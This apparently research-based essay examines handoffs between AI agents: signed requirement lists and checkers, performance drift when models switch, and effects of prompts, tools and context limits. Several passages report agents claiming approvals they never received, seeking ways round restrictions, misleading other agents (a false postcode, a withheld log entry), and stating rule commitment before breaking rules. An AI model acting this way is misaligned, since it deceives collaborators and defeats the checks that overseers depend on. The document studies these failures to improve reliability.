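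Typed fields are more useful when software or a strict instruction acts on them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues hand-wrote handoffs in which each fact carried a list of permitted audiences, and told the receiver to mention a fact only to an audience on its list. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek leaked nothing in 48 cases each. When the permissions were reversed, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 cases and DeepSeek in 38. Misspelling the field's name produced 23 and 18 leaks, respectively. An explicit rule in ordinary prose did about as well as the correct lists, so the field is useful mainly because a program can check it.

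### Checkers and signatures

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on small invented requests for things like IT access and vendor contracts. An orchestrating agent reads the request and writes a handoff. Two workers each propose some of the settings, and a merging agent makes the final decision. Each request has two binding requirements, several preferences and a withdrawn draft rule that looks binding.

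The handoff was free text, structured JSON, or a list of requirements. Each item on the list paired a sentence copied from the request with a condition that software could evaluate, such as that one setting must be 0 whenever another is 1. Software removed any item whose quotation did not appear in the request. After the merging agent decided, software tested the decision against every item, allowed one repair attempt, and abstained if a violation remained. In another version, a language model checked decisions made from the JSON handoff.

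The list can also carry a digital signature, a code computed from the text with a secret key that no model sees. If anyone changes the list afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the software stops. A valid signature proves only that the orchestrator's software signed this text, not that the list was complete or correct, and it can't make the receiver obey the list.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in a decision breaking a requirement.

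| Situation and handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack: JSON | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No attack: signed list | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Requirement altered in transit: JSON | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Requirement altered in transit: unsigned list | 79.2% | 50.0% | 91.7% |
| Requirement altered in transit: signed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False line added before signing: JSON | 79.2% | 72.2% | 97.2% |
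| False line added before signing: signed list | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

The zeros follow from how signatures work. The rows without an attack matter more for most handoffs. Without an attack, the signed list helped Qwen3-8B, which often broke requirements, but did slightly worse than JSON with the two more reliable models, though the researchers did not test that difference for significance. The software was enforcing items that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. Qwen's gain came from checking decisions and refusing bad ones. Structure alone contributed little, since free text led to violations in 62.5% of runs.

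The weak point is extracting the list. Of the 139 items that Qwen's lists kept, 54 were preferences the model had turned into requirements, the opposite of the erosion in Sun and colleagues' handoffs. When the researchers supplied a correct list, violations fell to zero, and correct decisions when there was no attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. When a false line entered the request before signing, every resulting violation came from a list that was already wrong.

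Software checked Qwen's decisions more accurately than a language model did. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the software caught 78.7% and the model 59.0%, and the software also raised fewer false alarms. If the handoff it checks against has been altered, a checking model compares the decision with the altered requirement instead of the original. With gpt-oss-20b, the violation rate after tampering was 83.3% with or without the checking model.

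Signing the note would not have prevented the error in the migration, because A itself had shortened the finance department's condition to "after sign-off". The signature would have guaranteed to B that this shortened phrase was authentic. A signature is useful when other software or agents handle the note on its way to B.

### The sign-off and the row count

The experiments suggest keeping a short record for each statement whose status matters, separate from the rest of the note. The next table shows these records for two statements in the migration, with invented details as before.

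| Field | Sign-off | Row count |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | STOP: "Nobody may drop the old invoices table until the finance department signs off." | STOP: do not switch the app over yet. Counts match for March, July and November; nine months are uncounted. |
| Source | The user's request, in request.md | A's own check, in agent_a.log; query in count_rows.sql |
| Owner | The finance department. Approval from engineering does not count. | B, which has to finish the count |
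| Condition for release | Written approval from finance that names this table | Matching counts for all twelve months |
| Confidence | The rule is certain. Finance had not approved by 09:30 on 3 June. | The copy is probably complete, judging by three months out of twelve. |
| Until then | Leave the table alone and ask finance | Copy the payments, but keep the app on the old tables |
| Check before acting | Look up the approval just before dropping the table, and confirm who gave it and for what | Run the query for the nine months and compare the totals |

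A quotes the prohibition from the request so that B can compare it with the original. The doubt about the row count is A's own, so B has no original to check it against. A has therefore written it as a condition on switching the app over, with an instruction to stop. The case for this wording is an inference from *Facts Without Rules*, where phrases that forbid something survived short summaries much better than hedges did. Nobody seems to have tested whether a hedge survives better when it is rewritten as a condition.

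Both checks can also run in software. In the style of Chen and colleagues' conditions, they would be

$$\text{drop table}=1 \Rightarrow \text{finance approval}=1$$

$$\text{switch app}=1 \Rightarrow \text{months matched}=12$$

The values on the right have to come from the approval system and the database. If B fills them in itself, it may enter 1 for finance approval after reading the engineering lead's message, and the check will pass.

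### What the protection costs

The records make the note longer, and every later agent has to read them. In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B and no attack, the unsigned list used 1.22 times as many tokens as JSON, and adding a checking model raised that to 1.52. Software evaluates the conditions in microseconds. A signed list also can't pass through a summariser, since any rewording breaks the signature.

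Unfinished work can be a bigger problem than extra token use. When there was no attack, the signed list made Qwen3-8B abstain in 39.6% of runs. It cut gpt-oss-20b's correct decisions from 97.2% to 63.9%, mostly because the model produced no usable list for 22% of the tasks.

Stricter checks before signing lead to more refusals. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that refuses to sign if, among other things, a sentence with a word like "must" has no matching item on the list. It blocked every violation that the false lines had caused, but it also refused 46% of ordinary requests for Qwen, 11% for gpt-oss and 22% for gemma. Of Qwen's 22 refusals, seven stopped a decision that would have broken a requirement, 11 made no difference because the run would have failed or abstained anyway, and four blocked a correct decision. The program's word lists came partly from the attacks it was tested on,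 so a differently worded attack might get through.

A pause is worthwhile if the action can't be undone, as with dropping a table, and someone can resolve the pause quickly. It isn't worth pausing over a misspelt heading. A should therefore reserve these records for the few statements that could lead to serious damage, and someone has to keep them current. If finance approves dropping the old table on 4 June and B relies on the 3 June entry without checking for the approval, the table will be kept for no reason.

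## When sender and receiver were trained differently

Even if Agent A copies the finance department's condition into its note word for word, Agent B may interpret it differently because another developer trained B's model. The coding handoffs could not show how much harm this does, because the models differed in ability as well as training. In the best measurements so far, a receiver's results often change when it continues another model's work, usually by a few points. They improve at least as often as they get worse, and it makes little visible difference whether the two models share a developer.

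### One turn after another model's conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model conduct a conversation up to its last turn and a different model write that turn. They did this for every ordered pair of nine models from five developers, on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Each model also went through every conversation alone. If $s_{A\to B}(e)$ is the score on conversation $e$ when model $A$ writes the early turns and model $B$ the last, the effect of the switch is

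$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}_e\left[s_{A\to B}(e)-s_{B\to B}(e)\right]$$

A negative value means $B$ did worse than it would have with its own history. Both scores come from the same conversation, so differences in difficulty between conversations cancel out.

In CoQA, the model answers ten consecutive questions about a passage, and a question may depend on earlier ones, for example by using "she". The F1 score measures how many words the last answer shares with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements that a program can check, such as a keyword or a maximum length, and the conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them.

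The effects ranged from −4.5 to +4.2 points on CoQA and from −7.6 to +13.1 on Multi-IF. Of the 72 switches between different models, 16 (22%) had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level on CoQA and 18 (25%) did on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about three or four (5%) on each benchmark.

The table shows each receiver's score with its own history, and the lowest and highest change in that score when one of the other eight models wrote the history.

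| Receiver | CoQA, own history | Change after others | Multi-IF, own history | Change after others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 68.9 | −1.0 to +4.2 | 33.3% | +6.1 to +13.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.7 | −1.0 to +1.3 | 43.4% | −1.5 to +6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 0.0 to +0.8 | 47.5% | −4.5 to +3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.6 | −2.1 to +0.2 | 50.0% | −6.1 to +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8 | −2.0 to +1.6 | 35.9% | +4.5 to +8.6 |
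| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.4 | −4.5 to −0.5 | 39.9% | −1.5 to +4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72.4 | +0.2 to +3.2 | 34.3% | −1.0 to +7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | +1.3 to +3.0 | 42.9% | −7.6 to +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | −0.8 to +0.7 | 46.5% | −4.5 to −0.5 |

Nine of the 16 significant effects of a foreign history on CoQA scores were improvements, as were 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF. Averaged over all 72 switches, a foreign history raised the score by 0.4 points on CoQA and 2.0 on Multi-IF. Weak receivers tended to gain and strong ones to lose, which looks more like an effect of ability than of unfamiliar training.

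The significant results are not fully independent. Thirteen of the 16 improvements on Multi-IF come from two receivers, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All eight comparisons for a receiver use the same baseline, the receiver's own run, so if that run happened to go badly, all eight would look like gains.

### What the two scores can show

The Multi-IF score also counts how well the first model met the requirements of the earlier turns, so it cannot isolate how the receiver read the history. When GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 46.5%, the same as Sonnet's own rate. In the two significant losses, the receiver also ended up close to the sender's own rate. Haiku fell to 35.4% after GPT-5-nano, which scores 33.3% alone, and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 43.9% after GPT-5-mini, which scores 43.4% alone. The receivers' scores may simply reflect the senders'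 successes and failures in the earlier turns.

CoQA is the better test of misreading because it scores only the receiver's answer and keeps the passage in context throughout, so no evidence is missing. However, its F1 score is sensitive to wording. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "in Paris" scores only 0.67, because half its words match. A receiver that picks up the sender's habit of giving short or long answers can gain or lose points without getting more or fewer facts right.

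Khraishi and colleagues note that switches within the GPT-5 family had almost no effect on CoQA, and suggest that shared conventions reduce the mismatch. The pattern does not hold on Multi-IF, where GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when it took over from GPT-5.2 and 9.6 when it took over from GPT-5-mini. Even on CoQA, shared conventions may not explain the result, because GPT-5-mini's and GPT-5.2's scores barely changed whichever model had written the history.

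Seven of the nine receivers took over from at least one model from the same developer. For each of the seven, the average change in CoQA score after these switches was within one point of the average after switches from other developers' models. On Multi-IF, the difference ranged from 5 points in favour of other developers to 4 points in favour of the same developer. Only ten of the 72 switches were between models from the same developer, so a small advantage for such pairs could still exist.

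### Influential senders and susceptible receivers

Khraishi and colleagues found that much of the table follows from two numbers per model. They fitted

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{A,B}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that sets the overall level. The prefix influence $\alpha_A$ measures how much a history by $A$ helps or harms other models. The suffix susceptibility $\beta_B$ measures how much $B$ gains or loses from histories by others. Both are relative to the other models in the test, and $\varepsilon_{A,B}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair.

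This model describes 72 effects with 17 free parameters and accounts for 83% of their variance on CoQA and 85% on Multi-IF. In a stricter test that predicts each switch from the others, the figures fall to 70% and 74%. For example, when DeepSeek follows GPT-5-nano on CoQA, the fitted model gives a loss of 3.3 points, compared with an observed loss of 4.5.

A penalty for mismatched training would show up mainly in $\varepsilon$, the pair's deviation from the formula, because a model's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same whoever its partner is. The researchers list the ten pairs on each benchmark that fit the formula worst. All 20 combine models from different developers, but so do 62 of the 72 pairs overall. Of the 20, 13 did worse than the formula predicts. This hints at a mismatch penalty, but the largest deviation was only 4.4 points.

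Susceptibility also depends on the task. Between the two benchmarks, the correlation was about 0.6 for a model's influence as a sender but only 0.2 for its susceptibility. Haiku gained from every foreign history on CoQA but lost two points on average on Multi-IF. A developer therefore cannot conclude from one kind of task that a model is a good receiver in general.

The experiment covers a single final turn, with reasoning effort set low on models that support it. An agent that works for 50 more steps could recover from a bad start or make further errors because of it.

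### Continuing another model's reasoning

A mathematical solution is a stricter test than a conversation, because every step depends on the ones before. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Relay*, had two models solve 5,000 competition-style problems, then gave the beginning of each solution to a smaller model to finish. They cut the solutions at 25%, 50% and 75% of their total log-probability, which accumulates faster where the original model gave its chosen words a lower probability.

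| Started by | Finished by | Finisher alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that model family plays a decisive role. In one of their main examples, Llama 70B scores 60.8% alone, but the score falls to 36.2% when Gemma 1B finishes its solutions. But Gemma 1B scores 36.3% alone, so starting from Llama 70B's partial reasoning made almost no difference to its score. At the same handoff point, Llama 8B did worse with reasoning from Llama 70B, a model in its own family, than it did alone.

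Across the four rows, each starter and each finisher appears once within its family and once outside it, so comparing the same-family average with the cross-family average removes the differences in ability. Same-family pairs were 2.1 points better when the handoff came after 25% of the solution, 2.2 points better after 50%, and 0.2 points worse after 75%. A two-point family advantage may be real, but it is small compared with the 20 points that Llama 8B gained from seeing more of Gemma's solution.

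*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used newer models trained to reason at length. Three stronger models, two from the Qwen family and one from OpenAI, wrote out their reasoning, and four weaker models received it. With the complete reasoning, the receivers scored very close to the stronger models. The average gap was 0.2 points on AIME (competition mathematics problems), 0.5 on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and 3.6 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Without that reasoning, the smallest receiver solves only 16% of the AIME problems.

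The receivers may only have copied the answer, even though this result looks like excellent understanding across developers. To check, the researchers cut the reasoning into ten parts and revealed one more part at a time. In one version the receiver had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first.

When receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text they received had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before that point. So the weaker models built on partial reasoning, including reasoning from other model families. In the logic puzzles, receivers first got the whole answer right after seeing an average of 38% of its components if they could continue reasoning, and 83% if they had to answer immediately.

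Two of the four receivers belong to the Qwen family. When a Qwen model wrote the reasoning and receivers had to answer AIME problems immediately, all four improved at almost the same rate as they saw more of the reasoning. The study tested only handoffs from stronger to weaker models, the direction in which a full record also helped in coding. Its method also requires visible reasoning, which some developers hide.

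### Two models working at the same time

A receiver that can reply can try to clear up a misunderstanding. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same small maze, drawn in symbols, with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents had to agree on every move and work out for themselves how to describe the maze.

If $a$ is the length of the shortest path and $b$ the distance still left from the last valid position, the score is

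$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

An agent pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75, so the score measures progress rather than success rate.

Agents with identical training can still misread each other. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in either order, so nothing alerted them to the mismatch.

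When two OpenAI models, o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 began the conversation and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. The models and mazes were the same, so the first message made the difference. o3 normally opened by defining the coordinate system, describing the start position and asking for the information it lacked. When gpt-4.1-mini opened without doing this, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned one move at a time.

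In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then took over. This considerably raised the scores of gpt-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When two weak models started the conversation, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had already talked.

Results from some mixed pairs suggest that models may work better with others from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with the stronger gpt-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 is a possible counterexample, since its pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-4.1 scored higher than any of these models did with a copy of itself, though the differences were within the margin of error. Pairs of copies had 40% lower odds of disagreeing than mixed pairs. Less disagreement isn't necessarily an advantage, because partners that make the same mistake won't disagree about it.

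*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 32 puzzles and 11 models. Every mixed pair includes gpt-4.1-nano, a weak OpenAI model that scores 0.35 out of 1 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger partner | With its own copy | With gpt-4.1-nano, stronger model first | With gpt-4.1-nano, nano first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
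| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

GPT-5 and gpt-4.1-nano come from the same developer, yet this pair did about as well as the others and had the largest drop in performance compared with two copies of the stronger model. Sun and colleagues say that one same-family pair is too few to detect a family effect. Speaking order mattered less for this pair than for those with o3, and GPT-5 did slightly better when the weaker model spoke first, so the large order effect with o3 is not a general rule.

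Conversations tended to fail in the same four ways. Agents stated things neither had seen, did not ask the partner for missing facts, did not combine the two views before deciding, or accepted the partner's answer without working it out again. A formula that predicted the losses of identical pairs from features such as message length and turn-taking also explained 41% of the variation among mixed pairs, so much of what goes wrong between different models probably also goes wrong between copies of the same model.

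A small model can do worse with guidance from a much more capable model than with guidance from a copy of itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in 10 of 12 comparisons in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet guided very small Qwen and Llama models. On school mathematics, for example, Qwen solved 58% of the problems with guidance from its copy and 46% with guidance from GPT-4o. Each task had at most 50 problems. GPT-4o and Claude also differ from the small models in both ability and developer, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

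### The same files behind a new model

Many agents keep their instructions and memories in files, and developers expect an agent to behave as before when they replace its model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*) gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three invented memories of resisting pressure. The models then faced 96 situations from 12 regulated fields and had to choose in each between following a rule and giving in to pressure.

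Gemma 4 31B chose a permitted action in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%, so replacing one model with another changed compliance by up to 3.3 percentage points. The 0.7-point difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance. The differences between Gemma and each of the other models were statistically significant, but one only barely, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

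The files raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no significant difference to the other two models. So a paragraph that a developer has refined with one model may not help the model that replaces it. Telling the model that its "backend infrastructure" had changed and that it should keep to its principles didn't measurably help.

Before each test, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. All three models said in every run that they were strongly committed to the rules, including in runs where they later broke one. An operator who only asks the new model whether it will follow the rules would notice no change.

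The models read text that the researchers had written, so the experiment did not test how one model reads another's notes. Kang and colleagues cite a study of that question by Goyal and Ray. When the notes were in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points after a model upgrade, depending on the direction of the model change. Notes with a fixed structure transferred reliably. If this holds up, the form of the notes matters more than the small differences in compliance suggest.

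### How the receiver goes wrong

A receiver can adopt the sender's style along with the content. A language model continues the text before it, so a history full of short answers, loose plans or careful checks makes more of the same likely. This fits o3's behaviour in the maze. It also explains why another model's history can help, since a weak model that continues an orderly conversation may stay orderly.

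The receiver may also treat earlier answers as settled. Khraishi and colleagues think this happens in CoQA, where DeepSeek had the whole passage but did worse after answers by GPT-5-nano. If an earlier answer identified the wrong person as "she", a receiver that stays consistent with that answer will get the next question wrong, even though rereading the passage would have corrected the mistake. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and a change in answer length could cause part of the drop.

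Models may also use the same word differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51, compared with about 37 for people. Most also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on "about even".

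Asking the models to explain their numbers made each one more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. Petridis and colleagues also had each model choose a phrase for a given number and later turn the phrase back into a number. Most models returned a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance, which means that as senders they could not reliably recover their own meaning from their own notes.

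The experiment presented the words alone, without a note or a task. In earlier work that Petridis and colleagues cite, models interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when they already believed the statement it qualified. If A writes that the copied table is "probably complete", a receiver that expects copies to succeed may therefore take the phrase to mean a higher probability than A intended.

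### Choosing and preparing a pair

A receiver's results on the task matter more than whether it comes from the sender's developer, and a shared developer is not worth paying extra for. The advantages measured so far from pairing models of the same family are inconsistent and mostly small, while differences in ability are often large. If two receivers are equally good and equally expensive, a shared developer is a reasonable tie-breaker.

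The effect of a handoff can depend on which model goes first, so a pair should be tested in the order in which it will be used. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 points on Multi-IF when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano gained 9.6 when it took over from Haiku. Developers can run this test on old conversations from their own system. The influence and susceptibility scores help them choose which pairs to test first, but the scores have to be estimated again for each kind of task.

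It helps if the more capable model sets the conventions at the start, even if a cheaper one does the rest. In the migration, this means stating the order of the priority scale, the units, the time zone and the exact names of both tables. One message from o3 was enough to help weaker models in the maze. The results with GPT-5 and gpt-4.1-nano suggest that settling these points matters more than which model speaks first. Conventions are also worth writing down when both agents are copies of the same model.

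It is better for the sender to give the evidence than a word for probability, as in the rewritten migration note. When the sender has only a judgement, "about 70% sure" avoids disagreement over what words like "possible" mean, though the number can still be wrong.

It is worth telling the receiver to go back to the source and rework any result it depends on. In the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, four added instructions recovered about 38% (95% margin ±14 points) of what pairs of identical agents lost by working together. The instructions were to state only what one of the agents had seen, ask for missing facts, combine both views, and work the answer out again before accepting it. Recovery fell to about 10% without the last instruction and to 18% without the one about asking. The study did not test the instructions on mixed pairs, but they address faults that both kinds of pair share.

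A weaker model may not independently check a stronger one's reasoning. The receivers in *Reasoning that Travels* often reached the right result because the text had already stated it, and they would presumably copy a wrong one as readily. Removing the final answer, or having the checker solve the problem before it sees the sender's work, makes the check independent.

Operators who replace the model behind a running agent should rerun a sample of the agent's past decisions with the new model and the old files, then compare the results with the original decisions. The sample should include cases in which someone presses the agent to break a rule. Operators should also record which model wrote each turn and look most closely at the first turn after the change.

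## When sender and receiver work under different settings

Even if Agent B ran a copy of Agent A's model, so that their training was identical, B could still fix the tickets in the wrong order. Suppose A knows that this client uses 5 for most urgent because it has the client's ticket guide in its system prompt. If B's system prompt doesn't include the guide, B will read "priority 1" as most urgent, as A would have without it.

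Copies of one model can misread each other even under identical settings, as two copies of Grok 3 did with their maze coordinates. Different settings add more causes of error. Experiments have measured some effects of a receiver's instructions and tools, but the effects of context limits, reasoning effort, sampling and hidden reasoning are mostly inferred from how the software works.

### Agents with private information

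*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had an isolated workspace with private documents, tools, credentials and instructions. It could list the other agents and their advertised abilities, but could interact with them only by sending messages and waiting for replies. The lead agent filed the finished product.

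The runs cover 488 scenarios, nearly half of them legal work. The agents share a goal in some scenarios, have partly different interests in others, such as software releases and security incidents, and have conflicting interests in negotiations. The agents ran in Claude Code with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, and in Cursor with Grok 4.6.

The researchers classified the failures into 20 kinds. They first had software tag events in the logs, such as which agents the lead contacted and whether it filed before a reply arrived. They then labelled behaviours in the runs, and merged and refined the labels until the categories stopped changing. Finally, they checked the most important tags against what had happened in each workspace. For example, if an agent claimed that a document was unavailable, they looked up who held it.

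| Category | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead never contacts an agent that holds a document it needs. A delegated task loses its price ceiling. |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | An agent files before a reply arrives. Two parties file records that should match but don't. |
| Verification | 4 | An agent accepts a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and carries on regardless. |
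| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent claims an approval it never received, reveals private information or looks for a way round a restriction. |

Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only to show which kinds of failure occur, and they don't report how often each one did. AI agents did much of the tagging, and people checked as much of it as they could, so the list may be incomplete. Each model also ran in a harness suited to it, so the effects of model and harness are hard to separate.

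Their most sweeping finding is that no agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents sometimes compared a claim with evidence they already had or repeated a calculation. The finding relies on automated tagging, which is weak evidence for a claim about every run because a single source check that the tagging missed would refute it.

The wording of the task strongly affected whether the lead asked for help. Leads tended to contact the other agents when the task named the documents they held, and often worked alone when it didn't. In one antitrust case, the lead contacted nobody, and its memo listed an expert report as "not provided", though another agent had it. A lawyer reading the memo would probably conclude that the report was unavailable. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1, because the grading covered only the memo, not how the agents had worked together.

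### System prompt and role

A system prompt gives an agent a purpose, and the agent interprets incoming messages in light of it. If A's prompt makes it responsible for keeping data safe, A reads "drop the old invoices table after sign-off" as a restriction on when the table can be dropped, while a copy of A prompted to finish migrations on schedule reads the message as a task to complete.

In Sun and colleagues' tests of repairs, prompting the receiver to check for visible authorisation nearly eliminated forbidden actions, even though the handoffs were just as damaged.

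Several of the cases Shekkizhar and colleagues describe involve only copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. In one, a buyer, a seller and an escrow platform, which holds the payment until delivery, disputed a parcel that had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent, playing a seller who covers up the error, told the platform that the delivery postcode matched the order. The platform's agent noticed that the two sides had given different tracking numbers and refused to pay the seller. But it believed the postcode claim, so it held the money when it should have refunded the buyer.

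In another case, the agent in charge of responding to a security breach gave the investigating agent a misleading hint that a suspicious log entry might be a technical artefact. The investigator recorded this as a possible explanation and left the field for the compromised service empty. The agent in charge withheld the entry that would have settled the question.

The senders in both cases were intentionally deceptive, but the cases still show that an agent can take at face value a statement shaped by the sender's private instructions, even if the sender is a copy of the same model.

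Two Claude agents on a legal team had an honest misunderstanding. The lead asked a specialist to compare two sets of findings and described a memo that only the lead had. The specialist replied that it had a single document and that the memo wasn't in it. Other specialists in the same position answered from the lead's description without mentioning that they didn't have the memo. A receiver that starts by listing what it has can expose a mistaken request before anyone relies on the answer.

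Separate roles can also prevent errors. In a software release, a Claude agent working as an engineer refused to write the approval for its own work because that was another Claude agent's job. Agent B would need a similarly clear rule about who may approve deleting the invoices table.

### Tools and permissions

A receiver can understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out because it lacks the necessary access, and better wording in the handoff can't fix that. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' tasks, a team of agents had to make changes in a company's business software. Teams scored 0.95 when the agent responsible for the changes had the necessary credential and 0.12 when no agent had it.

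An agent may also be wrong about its own tools. In a web research task, teams scored 1.00 when only the Codex agent had internet access and 0.67 when only the Cursor agent did, though these scores probably come from very few runs. In one run, the Cursor agent's built-in page-fetching tool failed twice, and the agent reported that it could not get online. A Codex agent with the same access used an ordinary command-line program and found the answer.

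Anthropic says that if a developer leaves a tool off a Claude subagent's list, the subagent works without it and sees no error or permission request. Suppose A tells such a subagent to count the rows for the remaining nine months, but the subagent can only read files. It may say that it can't run the query, or find A's earlier counts in a file and report those.

Products from the same company can differ in which tools subagents can use. In OpenAI's Agents API, subagents inherit the main agent's web search settings and its connections to outside services, but they can't use function tools, which run in the developer's own application. In the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, all agents share the same tools. An instruction telling a subagent to call a function tool would therefore work in the Responses API but fail in the Agents API.

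Permissions can cause the opposite problem, because the receiver may be able to do more than the sender could. A's harness required a person's approval before every deletion, so A never had to work out or record who should approve one. B's harness has no such check. A safeguard in the sender's harness may leave no trace in the record, so the receiver may read the whole record without learning that the safeguard existed. This is an inference from how permissions work, and the handoff experiments described so far did not measure it.

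### Context limit

A receiver may be unable to read the whole record if its context window is smaller than the sender's. Suppose A's record is 150,000 tokens and B's window holds 128,000, of which B needs 20,000 for its instructions, its tools and its own work. That leaves room for 108,000, so 42,000 tokens must be cut from the record.

If the harness removes the oldest turns without marking the gap, the user's request and the rule about the finance department are among the first things lost. B sees a record that begins in the middle of the work and may mistake the earliest visible message for the start. If the harness summarises the old turns instead, B faces the losses that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured in compaction. The example of silent removal is inferred from how context windows work, and real harnesses may handle an overlong record differently.

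A visible mark where the record was cut would let B look for the missing part. Anthropic describes a similar mark in Claude Code, where the harness labels a subagent's output as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit, so the main agent can identify the work as unfinished.

A small context window on the sender's side can also make its account less reliable. If A's harness has compacted its context twice, A may know its early work only from a summary of a summary. B should know this before it treats A's account of the first table as first-hand.

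### Reasoning effort and sampling

Sampling can make two copies of one model interpret the same note differently even when all their other settings match. Suppose the model gives an 80% probability to the reading that priority 1 is most urgent and 20% to the reverse, and that the choice depends on a single token. The sampling temperature, $T$, changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

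| Temperature | B picks the reading that is right for this client | Two copies pick the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 89% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the copies agree more often, but in this example they agree on the wrong reading. A developer who tests the handoff at a low temperature could get the same result in all 50 runs and mistake consistency for accuracy. The figures are calculated, and a real model's interpretation usually develops over many tokens.

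Reasoning effort probably matters most when the note contains a clue that the receiver has to notice. B could work out from the ticket descriptions that duplicate bills are more urgent than a misspelt heading, and then question the priority numbers. With low effort, it may simply start with priority 1. Heng's hidden-event tests varied reasoning effort only where a fact was missing, so they did not test this prediction.

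### Hidden reasoning

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, the receiver may not learn why the sender did something. Suppose A copied the invoices before the payments because each payment refers to an invoice number. If that reason appeared only in A's hidden reasoning, B sees that the invoices came first but not why. On the next client's migration, B may copy the payments first because that table is smaller.

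A second copy of A's model has the same problem, because it doesn't receive the hidden text either. There is little experimental evidence on how much the missing text harms handoffs. One hint comes from *AgentBaton*, where the log file had an advantage when Qwen took over from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol differed from the other senders in other ways besides its hidden reasoning.

The receiver can avoid the problem by going back to the sender with questions. According to Anthropic, a developer can resume a finished Claude subagent with its full history, including tool results and reasoning. The main agent can then ask why the subagent chose one approach over another. The built-in subagents for exploring and planning can't be resumed, so they can explain their choices only in their original output. When the sender won't be available later, its instructions should require it to state the reason for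 each important choice in its visible messages.

### Local conventions

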